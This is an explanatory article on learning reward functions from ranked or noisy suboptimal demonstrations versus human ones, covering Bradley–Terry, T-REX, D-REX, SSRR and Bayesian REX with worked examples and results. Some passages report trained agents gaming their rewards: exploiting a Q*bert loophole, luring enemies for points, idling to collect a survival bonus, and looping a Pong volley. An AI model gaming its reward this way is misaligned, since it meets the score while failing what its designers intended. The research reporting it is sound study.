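# Learning preferences from suboptimal synthetic demonstrations and from human demonstrations

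## Preference learning and the sources of its trajectories

Preference learning finds out what people want a robot or vehicle to do by showing them pairs of example behaviours, asking which of the two is better, and fitting a scoring rule to the answers. Suppose a simulated car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road. In one run, the car barely slows, loses two seconds and passes with half a metre to spare. In another, it trails the cyclist, loses twelve seconds, then swings far out across the centre line and passes with 1.8 metres to spare. Both passes are clumsy, but a person can still judge the second to be better, and a learning program can use that answer as evidence that the extra 1.3 metres was worth the extra ten seconds.

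*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) describes current driving algorithms as too cautious when they pass cyclists, and human drivers as often too aggressive. A designer could write the scoring rule by hand instead of asking people questions, as Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) did in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They generated four manoeuvres for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, which were overtaking with a small, medium or large gap and staying behind. They scored each on lane discipline, delay to the driver, and the cyclist's safety and comfort. Overtaking with the smallest gap scored best when the three criteria had equal weights, but other manoeuvres won under other weights. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which people are bad at stating.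 In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) ask people for comparisons instead, because people find it hard to put a number on an action or a whole manoeuvre.

A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, and usually actions, of a robot or vehicle. Here, it records the positions and speeds of the car and the bicycle at each moment, along with the steering and braking. The *scene* is the starting situation of a trajectory, meaning the positions, speeds and properties of the robot, the objects and other agents. The two passes above share a scene. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and most robot learning aims to produce one. A *controller* is any automatic rule, planner or trained policy that chooses the robot's actions, and it can be very simple. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal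 Experts* (2020), for example, builds controllers for robot arms by stringing together simple routines that each steer the hand towards the next waypoint.

A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory, such as progress, clearance or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). A *reward function* scores states or trajectories and represents what people want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a common simple form in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, so learning what someone wants means learning the weights. A *demonstration* is a trajectory offered to a learner as an example of behaviour, good or bad. Either pass could serve as a demonstration, although both are *suboptimal*, meaning that they score lower on the true objective than the best achievable behaviour. A *preference label* records which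 trajectory in a pair the judge found better.

### From labels to a reward function

The usual route from labels to rewards goes back to a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train neural networks on judgements of short video clips. Add up the reward $r$ over every state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ of a trajectory to get its total, $R = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that a judge prefers trajectory B to trajectory A:

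$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

Suppose the reward function, partway through training, gives 2 points per metre of clearance and takes off 0.1 per second of delay. (These features describe a whole pass and not a single step, but only the totals enter the formula.) The tight pass scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. The wide pass scores 2 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4. The predicted chance that a person prefers the wide pass is therefore

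$$\frac{e^{2.4}}{e^{0.8} + e^{2.4}} = \frac{11.02}{2.23 + 11.02} \approx 0.83$$

Training compares such predictions with the labels through the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the judge chose A, $\mu_A$ is 0 and $\mu_B$ is 1 if the judge chose B, and both are one half for a tie. If the judge picks the wide pass, this pair adds −log 0.83, or about 0.18, to the loss. If the judge picks the tight pass, it adds about 1.78, and training shifts the weights to make that choice more probable, by lowering the reward for clearance or raising the penalty for delay.

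The model can be adjusted to account for judges' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 0.83 to 0.80 and caps every prediction at 0.95. In *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for preference learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) multiply both totals by a "rationality constant" β. At β = 0 the judge chooses at random, at β = 3 the 0.83 becomes 0.99, and as β grows without limit the judge always chooses the higher total.

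Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{R(B)}$ gives $1/(1 + e^{-(R(B)-R(A))})$, which depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 100 points to both passes, or subtracting 100 from both, still gives 0.83. A preference label therefore carries no information about whether either trajectory is good, and the model doesn't need it. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the answer to one pairwise question holds at most one bit of information, much less than a demonstration. But labels are quick to collect. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and 700 labels were enough to train simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward function did.

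### Copying, inferring and comparing

How good a trajectory has to be depends on what a program uses it for, and preference learning is one of several uses.

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as the correct output, and fits a policy by supervised learning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a small drone that learned to follow a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, each labelled with the direction in which the hiker walked. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call the method a foundation of large-scale robot control. But cloning cannot distinguish a demonstrator's skill from their faults, so a car trained on demonstrations that pass cyclists too closely learns to do the same. Even with good data, a small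 error by the policy, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead to situations that no demonstration contains (*Physical AI*, 2026).

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing some reward function nearly optimally, and it searches for a reward function that would make this true. A separate step, reinforcement learning, then trains a policy by trial and error to score highly on that reward function. The advantage over cloning is that a reward function also applies in states the demonstrator never visited. When the assumption is false, the method can learn the wrong reward. For example, if it treats the tight pass as nearly optimal, it will infer that half a metre is plenty of room. The assumption also leaves *reward ambiguity*, the range of reward functions still consistent with the data. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal,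 as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) note in arguing for ranked demonstrations in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Many methods soften the assumption of near-optimality by treating the demonstrator as noisy, so that better trajectories are only more probable.

Some methods don't assume that demonstrations are good. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a system that was trained on states with known rewards and inferred a pick-and-place goal from gestures that reached towards the goal but never picked anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for the true reward, while every imitation method tested scored zero or less. Poor demonstrations can therefore reveal a goal, provided that the method doesn't treat them as good ones.

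Preference learning compares trajectories without trying to reproduce them, so it doesn't assume that the driver, human or machine, drove well. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a dataset of 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic situations. The average drive broke four of the paper's 14 driving rules, and only about 4% broke none, so the drives would make very poor demonstrations for cloning. Yet 65 annotators gave more than 40,000 judgements on which of two drives was more reasonable, and the typical annotator agreed with the pooled judgement on 84% of pairs.

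Behaviour used for comparisons need not be good, unlike behaviour that a learner copies, but not just any behaviour will do. The two options in a pair must differ in a way that matters and that the judge can perceive. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate too small a difference with the example of asking someone whether they would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The compared behaviour must also somewhat resemble what the trained policy will go on to do. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly, because its reward function had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

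### Who produces the behaviour and who judges it

Every preference label requires a source of trajectories and a judge that decides which trajectory is better. Either role can be filled by a human or a machine, and the Bradley–Terry formula is the same in each case, which may be why discussions so often conflate the two roles. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for instance, introduces the judge as a user who is "either human, or a proxy", and uses the same mathematics for both.

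A person can produce behaviour by driving, steering a robot remotely or moving its arm by hand, and can then rank the attempts, a case that Brown and colleagues allow for. A machine can also evaluate what people did. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which concerns medical care, a rule sorts recorded patient trajectories into good and bad, largely by whether the patient went into shock, and the method fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the resulting pairs. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a cruder method from robotics and game-playing research, in which Ibarz and colleagues assume that a human trajectory is always better than one of the agent's. More often, a machine produces the behaviour, and either people or another program evaluates it.

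| | A person judges | A machine judges |
|---|---|---|
| A person produces the behaviour | Demonstrators rank their own attempts (Brown and colleagues) | A rule sorts patient records by outcome (*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*) |
| A machine produces the behaviour | Contractors compare clips of a simulated robot (Christiano and colleagues) | A program compares a simulated robot's attempts using a known reward function (Lee and colleagues) |

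The word "synthetic" may describe either the trajectories or the preference labels. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), people compare trajectories "synthesized by the robot itself". *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) uses "synthetic teacher" for a program that always labels the trajectory with the higher task reward as preferred. The "synthetic" preferences of *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) involve both synthetic trajectories and synthetic labels: the researchers replaced a share of a trained policy's actions with random ones to get trajectories of varying quality, then labelled the pairs from the true reward. It is clearer to keep *synthetic demonstration* for behaviour that a controller produced, usually in simulation, and *scripted labeller* for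 a program that issues labels from a known reward function or rule. Some machine judges are not scripted, such as the vision-language model in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which takes in images and text together and judges the attempts of a simulated robot arm.

Confusing the source of the trajectories with the source of the preference labels leads to bad inferences. If a method learns well from poor synthetic demonstrations under a scripted labeller, that shows it can cope with poor behaviour, but gives very little evidence about whether it can cope with human labels. Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels on the same simulated robots and found that human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on one four-legged robot, where they did better. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that some older methods did better with scripted labellers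 than with people on easy tasks, and warns that evaluations using scripted labellers can mislead.

### Three positions on where trajectories should come from

Advocates of synthetic demonstrations argue that running controllers in random scenes produces varied behaviour with little effort, and that its low quality does little harm to a learner that only compares trajectories. Advocates of human demonstrations argue that people's behaviour, including its style and timing, carries information about what they want that a controller is unlikely to produce by chance. Others, including Bıyık and colleagues, would combine the two, using human demonstrations to set the rough shape of the reward function and comparisons between machine-generated trajectories to refine it.

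Synthetic and human demonstrations differ in coverage, bias and learning quality. Coverage is how much of the relevant range of scenes, behaviours and feature differences the data contain. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are more realistic, but find them hard to obtain for rare or dangerous situations. A simulator can supply several trajectories through the same scene in these situations, but annotators struggle to judge comfort and speed from a simulation. Bias is systematic error that comes from the source of the data, and both sources have it. Park and Levine show that earlier scripted controllers tend to push their actions to the limits of the allowed range or spread them too evenly, which people don't do. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that passengers want an automated car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so human demonstrations may not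 accurately show what people want from the car. Learning quality is how well the final policy does on the true objective for a given number of trajectories and labels and a given amount of human time. Wider coverage and less bias should improve it, but experiments are needed to determine by how much.

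## The case for suboptimal synthetic demonstrations

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a simple geometric argument suggests that poor trajectories do little harm to a learner that only compares them.

Suppose that a trajectory has two features, progress and clearance, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the reward is $w_p \times \text{progress} + w_c \times \text{clearance}$. A crude controller passes the cyclist three times:

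| Trajectory | Progress | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A person prefers B to A, and B to C. If the first label is right, B has a higher total than A, so $0.6w_p + 0.6w_c > 0.2w_p + 0.9w_c$, which simplifies to $0.4w_p > 0.3w_c$. If each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, this inequality divides the plane along a line through the origin, and only the weights on one side are consistent with the label. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the region on either side of it is called a half-space. The second label gives $0.5w_c > 0.3w_p$. Together, the two labels imply that both weights are positive and that the ratio of the progress weight to the clearance weight is between 0.75 and 1.67.

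Doubling both weights doesn't change any ranking, so only the direction of the weights matters. The possible directions form a circle, and two labels have narrowed them from 360 degrees to about 22.

Suppose a trajectory D, which the learner has not seen, has progress 0.8 and clearance 0.7. Because D beats B on both features and both weights are positive, every remaining reward function ranks D above B, and therefore above A and C. The learner can recognise behaviour better than any it has seen, which is how a policy can outperform its demonstrations. But a trajectory E with progress 0.3 and clearance 1.0 beats B only if the ratio is below 1.33, and the 22 degrees include ratios above and below that, so the labels don't determine whether E or B is better.

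As in the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between the trajectories matters. Between B and A, it is +0.4 in progress and −0.3 in clearance. A much worse pair, with features (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), has the same difference and would give the same constraint. (The Bradley–Terry model softens the cut, by making weights on the wrong side less probable instead of impossible, so one mistaken label need not exclude the truth.)

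Some ambiguity will usually remain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions often fit even infinite data, but that this does no harm if they all lead to the same outcome. In the example, the remaining 22 degrees are harmless if the car must choose among A, B, C and D, but could matter if E is also available.

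### The theory of ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) derived formal results from this geometry in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They estimate the reward for a state $s$ as $\hat{R}(s) = w^T\phi(s)$, the weighted sum of its features. The true reward is $R^*(s) = \hat{R}(s) + \epsilon(s)$, where $\epsilon(s)$ is the error. A policy's score $J$ is its expected total true reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. $\Phi_\pi$ is the list of expected feature totals under policy $\pi$, discounted in the same way.

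Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ is certain to outscore the average demonstration. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, it is enough that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the feature totals of the optimal policy and those of the learned one, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the reward of any state. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the largest reward error is 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If each state's reward is at most 1, the highest possible score is 100, and a demonstrator who falls short of the optimal policy by more than $2 + \epsilon_\Phi$ points leaves room for improvement.

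Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet, as long as the learned reward stays accurate. But $\epsilon_\Phi$ is small only if the learned policy behaves much like the optimal one, so the theorem mostly confirms that a nearly optimal policy beats a bad demonstrator. Learning an accurate reward from bad demonstrations is harder, and the other results address that problem.

Proposition 1 shows that a reward function can explain an expert's behaviour perfectly and still misjudge other policies. The expert's policy can be optimal under both $R^*$ and $\hat{R}$ while $\hat{R}$ gives the same score to two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, even though $\pi_1$ is far worse under $R^*$. The proof uses a single choice among three actions, which lead to a good state, a poor one and a terrible one. The expert always picks the good state. A reward of 1 for that state and 0 for the other two explains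 this behaviour, so a learner that watches only the expert may treat the poor and terrible states as equally bad. If the route to the good state later closes, the learner has no reason to prefer the poor state to the terrible one. Ranking a trajectory from each policy, $\tau^* \succ \tau_2 \succ \tau_1$, forces $\hat{R}$ to score $\pi_2$ above $\pi_1$.

Proposition 2 generalises the point. Knowing that $\pi^*$ is optimal restricts the weights to the region

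$$H_{\pi^*} = \bigcap_{\pi' \in \Pi} \{w : w^T(\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\pi'}) \geq 0\}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration. The reward ambiguity $G$ is the volume of such a region, with the length of $w$ capped at 1 to keep it finite. If $H_{\text{ranked}}$ is the region left by a complete ranking of $\Pi$, then $G(H_{\pi^*}) \geq G(H_{\text{ranked}})$. The proof is short: a complete ranking contains every comparison between the best policy and the rest, and adds the comparisons among the rest. In the cyclist example, knowing that B is the best of the three leaves 22 degrees. If the person also compares the two losers and prefers C, that leaves about 10 degrees, and if they prefer A, about 12.

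But the ranking in Proposition 2 includes the optimal policy, so the result doesn't show that ranked bad behaviour beats an expert. A label on A and C alone would leave 180 degrees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) has a similar limit. It finds that suboptimal experts can greatly shrink the set of compatible rewards, but its learner observes them alongside an optimal agent.

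Corollary 1 concerns the number of comparisons. To remove $x$ per cent of the ambiguity, it suffices to have

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

random half-space constraints. For 99%, $k = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, so seven constraints are enough, and they leave 1/128 of the original volume, or 0.8%. Three more would bring it below 0.1%.

This is too optimistic, even for random constraints. The proof assumes that all wrong weights are equally easy to eliminate, so that each constraint halves what remains. But weights close to the true ones contradict very few labels. With two features, if the difference between the trajectories is equally likely to point in any direction and every label is correct, $k$ labels leave an average of exactly 360/(k + 1) degrees of the circle of possible weights. Seven labels therefore leave 45 degrees, which removes 87.5% of the circle, and removing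 99% takes 99 labels. Seven labels are enough to remove 99% only if someone picks each pair of trajectories so that its label will split the remaining weights in half.

Real pairs are not random constraints either, and Brown and colleagues call sampling such constraints infeasible in practice. The pairs come from particular controllers in particular scenes, and the features of their trajectories tend to be correlated. Suppose a clumsier controller makes less progress and leaves less clearance. Two comparisons between better and worse runs might then give differences of (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4). Those two labels leave 164 degrees, compared with 22 for the pairs in the example, because they show that progress and clearance are good but give little information about how to trade one off against the other. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would add little, so the geometry supports using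 bad trajectories only if they are bad in different ways.

### T-REX: learning from ranked failures

An earlier paper by Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which applies the idea using neural networks, without hand-chosen features. T-REX takes trajectories ranked from worst to best, uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a network that assigns a reward to each state, and trains a policy on that reward. It needs only a camera's or simulator's record of the states, not the demonstrator's actions.

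Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on short clips. For most of the Atari video games in the study, it used 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and gave every clip the rank of the trajectory it came from. The clip from the better trajectory never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one, which keeps T-REX from comparing the end of a bad game with the beginning of a good one.

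The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent in training. The researchers saved copies of its policy (checkpoints) at intervals and recorded each one playing. They ranked the recordings by their true scores, and hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. In a second experiment, they showed pairs of the same recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and used the majority vote of six workers on each pair.

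| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

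With the true ranking, the best of three T-REX training runs beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. T-REX scored nothing on Hero, a maze game with several objectives. On Q*bert, its policy learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board for points, which no demonstration had shown. A cloning method given the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

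Results were also mixed on simulated robots whose task is to move forward. From the nine worst demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, T-REX learned to travel 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best of those demonstrations. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX travelled 15.1 units and the best demonstration 3.7. Training on the true reward gave a close result of 15.9. But on the four-legged Ant, T-REX travelled only 7.3 units, while the best demonstration in the larger set travelled 54.6. The reward function T-REX learned for Ant tracked the true one less closely.

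The crowd labels were 63% to 88% accurate, except in Enduro (59%), and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of success, since T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with 63% accuracy but failed in Pong with 80%. To measure tolerance of errors more carefully, the researchers swapped neighbouring trajectories in Hopper's ranking, and T-REX performed well until about 15% of pairs were wrong. These swaps mostly confuse trajectories of similar quality, so the 15% figure may not apply to labels that mistake a terrible run for a good one.

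T-REX can even learn without explicit rankings. The researchers ordered the robot demonstrations by when the agent had produced them in training, assuming that later ones were better, and most results were comparable to those with the true ranking. HalfCheetah travelled 51.4, compared with 46.9 under the true ranking, but Hopper dropped from 15.1 to 10.7.

T-REX can also learn from human demonstrations. Given 12 recordings of novice players for each of five games, it beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed on Ms Pacman and scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, both of which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze. The successes with bad human play support the argument about comparisons, but they give no special reason to prefer synthetic demonstrations.

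A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that ranking demonstrations can greatly reduce the number of preference labels needed. Ibarz and colleagues had combined expert human demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels, and beat the best demonstration in three of nine games. T-REX used at most 66 comparisons per game, and its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse. But the method with expert demonstrations reached higher absolute scores in four of the seven games that both attempted. T-REX could outperform its poor demonstrators, but good demonstrations still helped a policy to play well.

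The main weakness of this evidence is that the synthetic demonstrations depended on the true reward. The checkpoints came from an agent that was training on that reward, which in most of the experiments was also used to rank them. Checkpoints from such an agent differ mainly in how well they do the task, which is exactly the variation a learner needs. People usually learn a reward function from preferences because they don't have one, and without one they can't produce demonstrations this way. The time-based ranking also depends on the true reward, since later trajectories were better only because the agent was learning from it. In the crowd experiment, the labels no longer came from the true reward, but the trajectories still came from an agent trained on it.

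### D-REX: making bad behaviour by adding noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced with the theorems above, gets its ranking another way. It starts from a few unranked demonstrations and deliberately makes worse ones:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a series of noise levels $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At each step of a run, take a random action with probability $\epsilon$, and the cloned policy's action otherwise.
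3. Record several runs at each noise level.
4. For any two runs at different levels, label the one with less noise as better.
5. Fit a reward function to these labels with T-REX, and train a new policy on it by reinforcement learning.

Features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, those that become rarer are probably good, and those that stay the same probably don't matter. Nobody has to label anything, and the demonstrations only need to be clearly better than random behaviour.

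Brown and colleagues also argue that more noise means worse behaviour. If the cloned policy picks the best action with probability $\beta$, and there are many possible actions, then a run of $T$ steps at noise level $\epsilon$ contains about $T(1 - \beta(1 - \epsilon))$ suboptimal actions. At $\beta = 0.8$, about 20% of actions are suboptimal with no noise, 60% with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and all of them with $\epsilon = 1$. The calculation assumes one best action per state and treats the states as independent. In their experiments, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

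For the two simulated robots, D-REX started from a single suboptimal demonstration of 1,000 steps and made five runs at each of 20 noise levels. For seven Atari games, it started from ten demonstrations and made 20 runs at each of five levels. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks; the exception was Pong, where the score fell from 14 to −9.5. HalfCheetah improved from 188 to 973 and Hopper from 1,168 to 2,072, although a rival imitation method reached 2,700 on Hopper. On Atari, the average gain over the best demonstration was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

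Some of this success may come from simply rewarding survival, which would fit the labels quite well in many games because noisier players die sooner. Brown and colleagues tested this by training agents on a constant reward of 1 per step. D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong, but they still beat the best demonstration in three of the six games where D-REX did so (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert). The evidence that D-REX learned more than a reward for survival is strongest in Enduro and Seaquest, where it scored 248 and 801 and the constant reward scored 0 and 1.

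D-REX also needed a little human help on Atari. The learned reward often gave agents a small bonus just for existing, and some then sat at the start screen collecting it. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge of the games to the reward function, and that doing nothing may be the best option in very risky settings.

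D-REX depends less on the true reward than T-REX does. Its demonstrations also came from agents partly trained on that reward, but it needs only a few, which a person could supply. The noise provides both the variety and the ranking. However, the labels contain no judgement about what anyone wants beyond the assumption that the demonstrator was doing something right. If the demonstrator passes cyclists too closely, random steering will usually make the passes worse in other ways, so the labels will rank the original close passes above the noisier ones.

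### Does more noise mean proportionally worse behaviour?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accept that noise makes behaviour worse but object to how D-REX uses this. D-REX keeps only the order of the noise levels and discards the amounts. Take three runs with increasing noise, and let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the totals that the reward function gives them. The loss pushes $r_2$ below $r_1$ and above $r_3$ with equal force, so for any fixed $r_1$ and $r_3$ it is smallest at

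$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

In the theorem, the middle run's score doesn't depend on its exact noise level. It falls halfway between the other two scores whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise might do almost no damage. The theorem treats each run's total reward as a free number, while a real reward network has to compute it from the states in the run, so D-REX won't necessarily go this far wrong, but the loss pushes it in that direction.

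To see what noise really does, Chen and colleagues added it to policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five Atari games and five simulated robots. Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, $x_0$ sets where the drop happens, $k$ sets how steep it is, and $c$ and $y_0$ set its size and position. The curve fitted the true scores with an average $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. Its shape varied from task to task, so no single rule for converting noise into quality would work for all of them.

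Their alternative is self-supervised reward regression (SSRR). It first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a rough reward function to distinguish the policy's behavior from them. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward function, and fits the S-curve to the scores to smooth out their errors. Finally, it trains a new reward function so that each run's total reward matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. A modified first stage, Noisy-AIRL, also trains the rough reward function on noisy runs, which makes its scores for them more reliable.

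In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report a correlation with the true reward of about 0.95, against about 0.75 for prior work. The full results vary much more than those averages suggest. This table separates the two changes, the method of fitting the reward and the source of the noisy runs:

| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, cloned policy | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
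| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | −0.050 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.970 |

D-REX as originally designed, with a cloned policy, averages only 0.48. The 0.75 figure appears to use a Hopper result of 0.797, which D-REX achieved with runs from ordinary AIRL. On Hopper, nearly all the improvement came from better trajectories, since both fitting methods failed with the cloned policy and worked with Noisy-AIRL. On Ant, the fitting method mattered much more. Chen and colleagues also changed Hopper and Ant so that a run no longer ended when the robot fell, because otherwise any constant positive reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one.

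Policies trained on the SSRR rewards scored roughly three times as high as the average demonstration, and 87.5% higher than policies trained with D-REX. For each method, however, the researchers picked whichever of five reward functions correlated best with the true reward, which an ordinary user could not do. They also tried SSRR on a real robot arm, using five mediocre table-tennis strokes that a person had demonstrated by moving the arm. The learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations and succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL.

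SSRR confirms that an accurate reward function can be learned from deliberately degraded behaviour, but it weakens the case for using pairwise comparisons to do so. It estimates how bad each trajectory is and fits the reward function directly to those scores. On the same trajectories, this worked better than D-REX's comparisons in eight of nine tests.

The same researchers later argued, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), that the damage from a random action depends on whether it happens in a vital state, so two runs with equal noise may differ greatly in quality. Noise also produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. For example, a car that jerks its wheel at random is unlikely to pass other cars smoothly but too closely. The researchers propose degrading the policy systematically instead, and report comparable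 or better correlations with the true reward.

### Ranked random behaviour against expert demonstrations

None of these experiments directly compares ranked bad behaviour with the same amount of expert behaviour. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in an appendix to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how probable each set of weights is, instead of settling on one. They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the same probabilities from demonstrations it assumes are nearly optimal.

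The test used 100 random worlds, each a 6 × 6 grid with four features scattered over its squares and randomly chosen true weights. One method received optimal demonstrations. The other received the same number of completely random walks from the same starting squares, ranked by the true reward. The researchers then found the best policy under each method's average estimate and measured how far it fell short of the true optimum:

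| Number of trajectories | Optimal demonstrations | Ranked random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.044 | 1.779 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

When there were ten or more trajectories, walks generated without any skill were as informative as perfect demonstrations. Two walks provided very little information because ranking them gives only one comparison.

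Further tests in the appendix show that the ranking was responsible for the low loss. When the inverse reinforcement learning method received the random walks, its loss stayed at about 3 regardless of their number, because the method treats demonstrations as nearly optimal. Sorting 20 walks into good and bad groups helped, but the lowest loss was still 0.843, compared with 0.006 for the full ranking. The researchers also gave Bayesian REX optimal demonstrations, each labelled as better than random walks. With 30 demonstrations the loss was 0.034, more than five times the loss from 30 random walks ranked among themselves. Comparing optimal behaviour with random walks is easy and leaves most of the weights' relative sizes undetermined, as one would expect from Proposition 1.

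This is the clearest evidence that comparisons can replace expertise, but the setting favored them. Ranking ten walks produces 45 pairwise comparisons, so equal numbers of trajectories did not mean equal amounts of human work. The rankings contained no mistakes, and the method was given the four relevant features in advance. A random walk on a small grid also visits many combinations of features, whereas a robot arm that moves at random may never touch the object, which would make all its trajectories equally useless for learning how to grasp.

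### Bad behaviour in current robot reward models

Researchers have since extended the argument from small simulations to large reward models that score videos of robots. Many such models learn from expert videos by assuming that progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A failed attempt has no such obvious scores, since the robot may lift a cup, drop it and start again. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead. Its model learns progress scores from expert videos, but for a failed attempt it needs only the label that a successful attempt at the same task was better. The training program generates these labels automatically, along with others that rank a normal clip above one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

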